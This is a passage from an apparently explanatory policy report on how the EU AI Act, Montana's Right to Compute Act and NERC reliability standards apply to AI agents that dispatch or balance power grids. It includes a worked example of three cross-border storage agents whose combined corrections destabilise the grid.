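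Whether a grid agent counts depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's 2024 definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover a dispatch agent. But one of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its purpose, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

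On the narrow reading, an agent that monitors a transformer for overheating is high-risk, but an agent that dispatches the region's power stations may not be, because the grid can't run without dispatch. A court might well reject this odd result, since a recital can't override the law's articles. Until a court does so, a supplier has a reason to describe its agent as an optimiser, because that could keep it out of the high-risk category.

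Article 14 covers human oversight. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally.
2. Stay aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret its output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
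5. Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The fifth item is the most useful for a grid, because a button that only cuts the power from a battery wouldn't satisfy it. The first three are harder to enforce. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article sets a minimum share of errors they must catch. A utility could meet the requirements on paper with a trained dispatcher who, like Anthropic's testers, approves most dangerous requests.

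EU lawmakers postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. Under the Act's transitional rules, systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A utility that installs an agent in November 2027 may therefore avoid the duties for years if its supplier's model updates don't count as significant changes.

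### Montana's missing shutdown clause

The US state of Montana nearly required a kill switch for AI-controlled infrastructure. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have needed a tested way to run the facility without AI and a plan that they reviewed every year.

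Legislators removed these duties before passing the bill, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms. The final version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The tracker still lists the law under its old title, which includes the words "requiring shutdowns".

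The remaining duty is weak. The operator has to write the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act names no regulator to read the policy and sets no penalty for failing to write one. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term it doesn't define. It also exempts tools that give users information or recommendations in natural language, if they have an acceptable use policy that bans unlawful content, so a chat-based adviser like Hangzhou's could be exempt. The Act also cites an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, and the error remains in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

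The Act's main purpose is to protect the right to own and use computers, so it may make later safety rules harder to pass. The first draft listed the ability to shut down an AI system as an example of a compelling government interest. The final version lists the risk management policy instead. A Montana agency that wanted to require a kill switch might have to show that the rule was "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored".

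### North American reliability standards

Grid operators in the United States and Canada already have binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops mandatory reliability standards and enforces them with federal, state and provincial regulators, as Robb (2026), its chief executive, told Congress in March. FERC, the federal commission that oversees NERC, approved CIP-003-11, one of NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards for cyber security, together with severity levels for violations.

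A practitioner writing for Energy Central points out that almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI, so they neither allow nor forbid it. They still limit where a utility can use AI, because they protect the equipment regardless of what controls it.

The CIP-010 standard requires utilities to record the configuration of important systems and control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a gap in this control. When a supplier updates the model behind an AI tool, the tool may behave differently even though nothing in the recorded configuration has changed.

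NERC's newest proposals on AI concern its electricity use. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and the grid operator PJM submitted separate plans to FERC in November 2026 for data centres and other computational loads. NERC's rules would apply to loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). They treat a data centre as a large customer and would not cover the dispatch of power stations by an agent running inside it.

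Officials who discuss AI in the control room mostly describe it as an adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for staff. Texas RE (2026), the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, told utilities in a presentation that AI "supports human decisions". An adviser is at step 1 on the scale of authority, and a rule written for one wouldn't settle what an agent at step 3 may do.

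Voluntary projects are addressing that question. EPRI (2026) has a framework of autonomy levels and plans to add an open-source tool for assessing each use and templates for documenting the evidence about a system. NERC is a founding member of the project (T&D World), so parts of the framework could later influence binding standards. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* offers grid operators a self-assessment that matches uses of AI to their possible consequences and the maturity of the technology.

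The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) is a more detailed proposal. Its author's website, *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, describes 111 controls (specific safeguards, such as required checks or records) in 11 domains. The author has mapped them to NERC's CIP standards and to several general frameworks for AI and industrial security. A companion paper from May 2026 uses the controls to look for gaps in the CIP standards. The framework and the companion paper are both on SSRN, which hosts research that journals may not have reviewed, and utilities don't have to follow either one.

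### Three companies in two countries

These rules mostly apply to one organisation and its own systems. To test them on a shared grid, suppose three companies run storage agents on it. Companies A and B are in an EU country, and company C is in a neighbouring non-EU country on the same grid, as Switzerland is. Every five minutes, each agent reads the same imbalance between supply and demand and corrects 80% of it.

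Any one agent alone would cut a 100 MW surplus to 20 MW. Any two would turn it into a 60 MW shortage, then a 36 MW surplus, and the swings would die out. All three turn it into a 140 MW shortage, then a 196 MW surplus. After 25 minutes the shortage is 538 MW, more than the two countries' combined reserves of 500 MW.

A regulator in the EU country who tested A and B together would find nothing wrong. The danger exists only across the border, and every company can show that its agent works as designed. But a fast cascade leaves only seconds to respond, whereas 25 minutes is enough time for people to respond if they know what is happening and who is allowed to act.

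The two grid operators are the most likely to notice, because balancing the grid is their job. They would see the swings but not the rule inside each agent. The EU Act requires suppliers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. This duty addresses the right problem, but A's supplier has no access to C's data. The duty would also apply only if the agents counted as safety components, which is doubtful for storage agents that trade.

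Either operator could end the swings by stopping just one agent in its own country, assuming it has that power over storage companies. But each has a reason to wait for the other to act, because a stop would cost a local company money while benefiting both countries. If the neighbour had three such agents and the EU country had one, the swings would keep growing even after the EU operator stopped its local agent. The EU operator would then have to persuade its neighbour to act or cut the lines between them, which would also cut off imports. H.R. 9917, the US kill switch bill, wouldn't help in a similar US case, because its orders would go to the largest AI developers.

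If A and B were in the United States and C in Canada, the operators would have more rules in common, because NERC's standards are mandatory in both countries. Enforcement would still be divided, since NERC's authority in the US comes from a federal law, while provincial regulators are responsible in Canada.

Each company would hold its own records. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The six agencies recommend a unified log of all communication between agents, but in this case it would be empty because the agents never exchanged messages and affected one another only through the grid. Investigators would need each agent's readings and commands on a common clock. If C's clock ran five minutes slow, its commands would appear one round too early, and A and B would seem to be reacting to C.

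The law is least clear on liability. The EU Act provides for fines but doesn't create a right to compensation. A revised EU product liability directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim for injuries and property damage caused by defective products. The test for a defect includes the foreseeable effects of other connected products, so a claimant could argue that A's supplier should have expected agents like C's. The supplier could reply that its agent was stable with any one of the others. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a factory that lost a day's production would have to rely on contracts or national law.

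| Question | Existing duty or power | Gap in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the agents together? | EU suppliers must consider how high-risk systems interact with others. | None of these rules assigns a joint test across companies and borders. |
| Who must notice? | Grid operators balance supply and demand. | They see the swings but not the agents' rules. |
| Who may order a stop? | Operators and regulators act within their own territory. | Neither side can give orders to all three companies. |
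| Who holds the records? | EU companies keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. | The agents may not be high-risk, and C's logs may be out of reach. |
| Who is liable? | Regulators can fine rule-breakers, and individuals can claim for defective products. | Each agent may be lawful and free of defects on its own. |

The Australian government's risk report at least identifies this situation, which it calls federated governance. Cornell Policy Review's *Unified by Design* argues that without unified standards, utilities can't ensure accountability for what agents do. The example of the three companies partly supports that argument, but their situation wouldn't change if each company met the same standard separately.

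### The case against more rules

Opponents of new rules can point out that a utility is responsible for the reliability of its grid whether a person, a relay or an agent made the mistake. Rules about results also stay useful longer than rules about technology. NERC's standards still apply to agents that didn't exist when it wrote them, while an EU definition may not cover a dispatch agent. Even the six agencies advise organisations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

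Detailed duties can also become box-ticking. A utility can already comply with Montana's law by writing a document that nobody has to read, and a longer list of duties wouldn't necessarily be better. If each of AAIGF-E's 111 controls took an engineer one day to document, the work would take about five months. The engineer might find more dangerous faults by spending that time testing the agents in simulated heatwaves.

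This argument is strongest for a single utility that owns its equipment and knows what its agents do, and weaker where existing law doesn't apply. The federal law behind NERC's standards excludes local distribution, where most home batteries connect. Regulators also can't enforce a standard against agents they don't know about. New York's regulators ordered their inventory partly because of what Utility Dive calls utilities' "growing dependency" on AI. Penalizing companies after a blackout also does little to prevent blackouts that no single company could have foreseen.

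A technical limit on the three companies' combined response, like the N-1 limit on power line loads, would fix the problem without another general law on AI. If the two grid operators allowed each agent to correct at most 30% of an imbalance, a surplus of 100 MW would shrink to 10 MW. The operators could add a shared clock for records and an agreement on which agent stops first. They would also have to count the agents jointly and lower the limit if many more joined.
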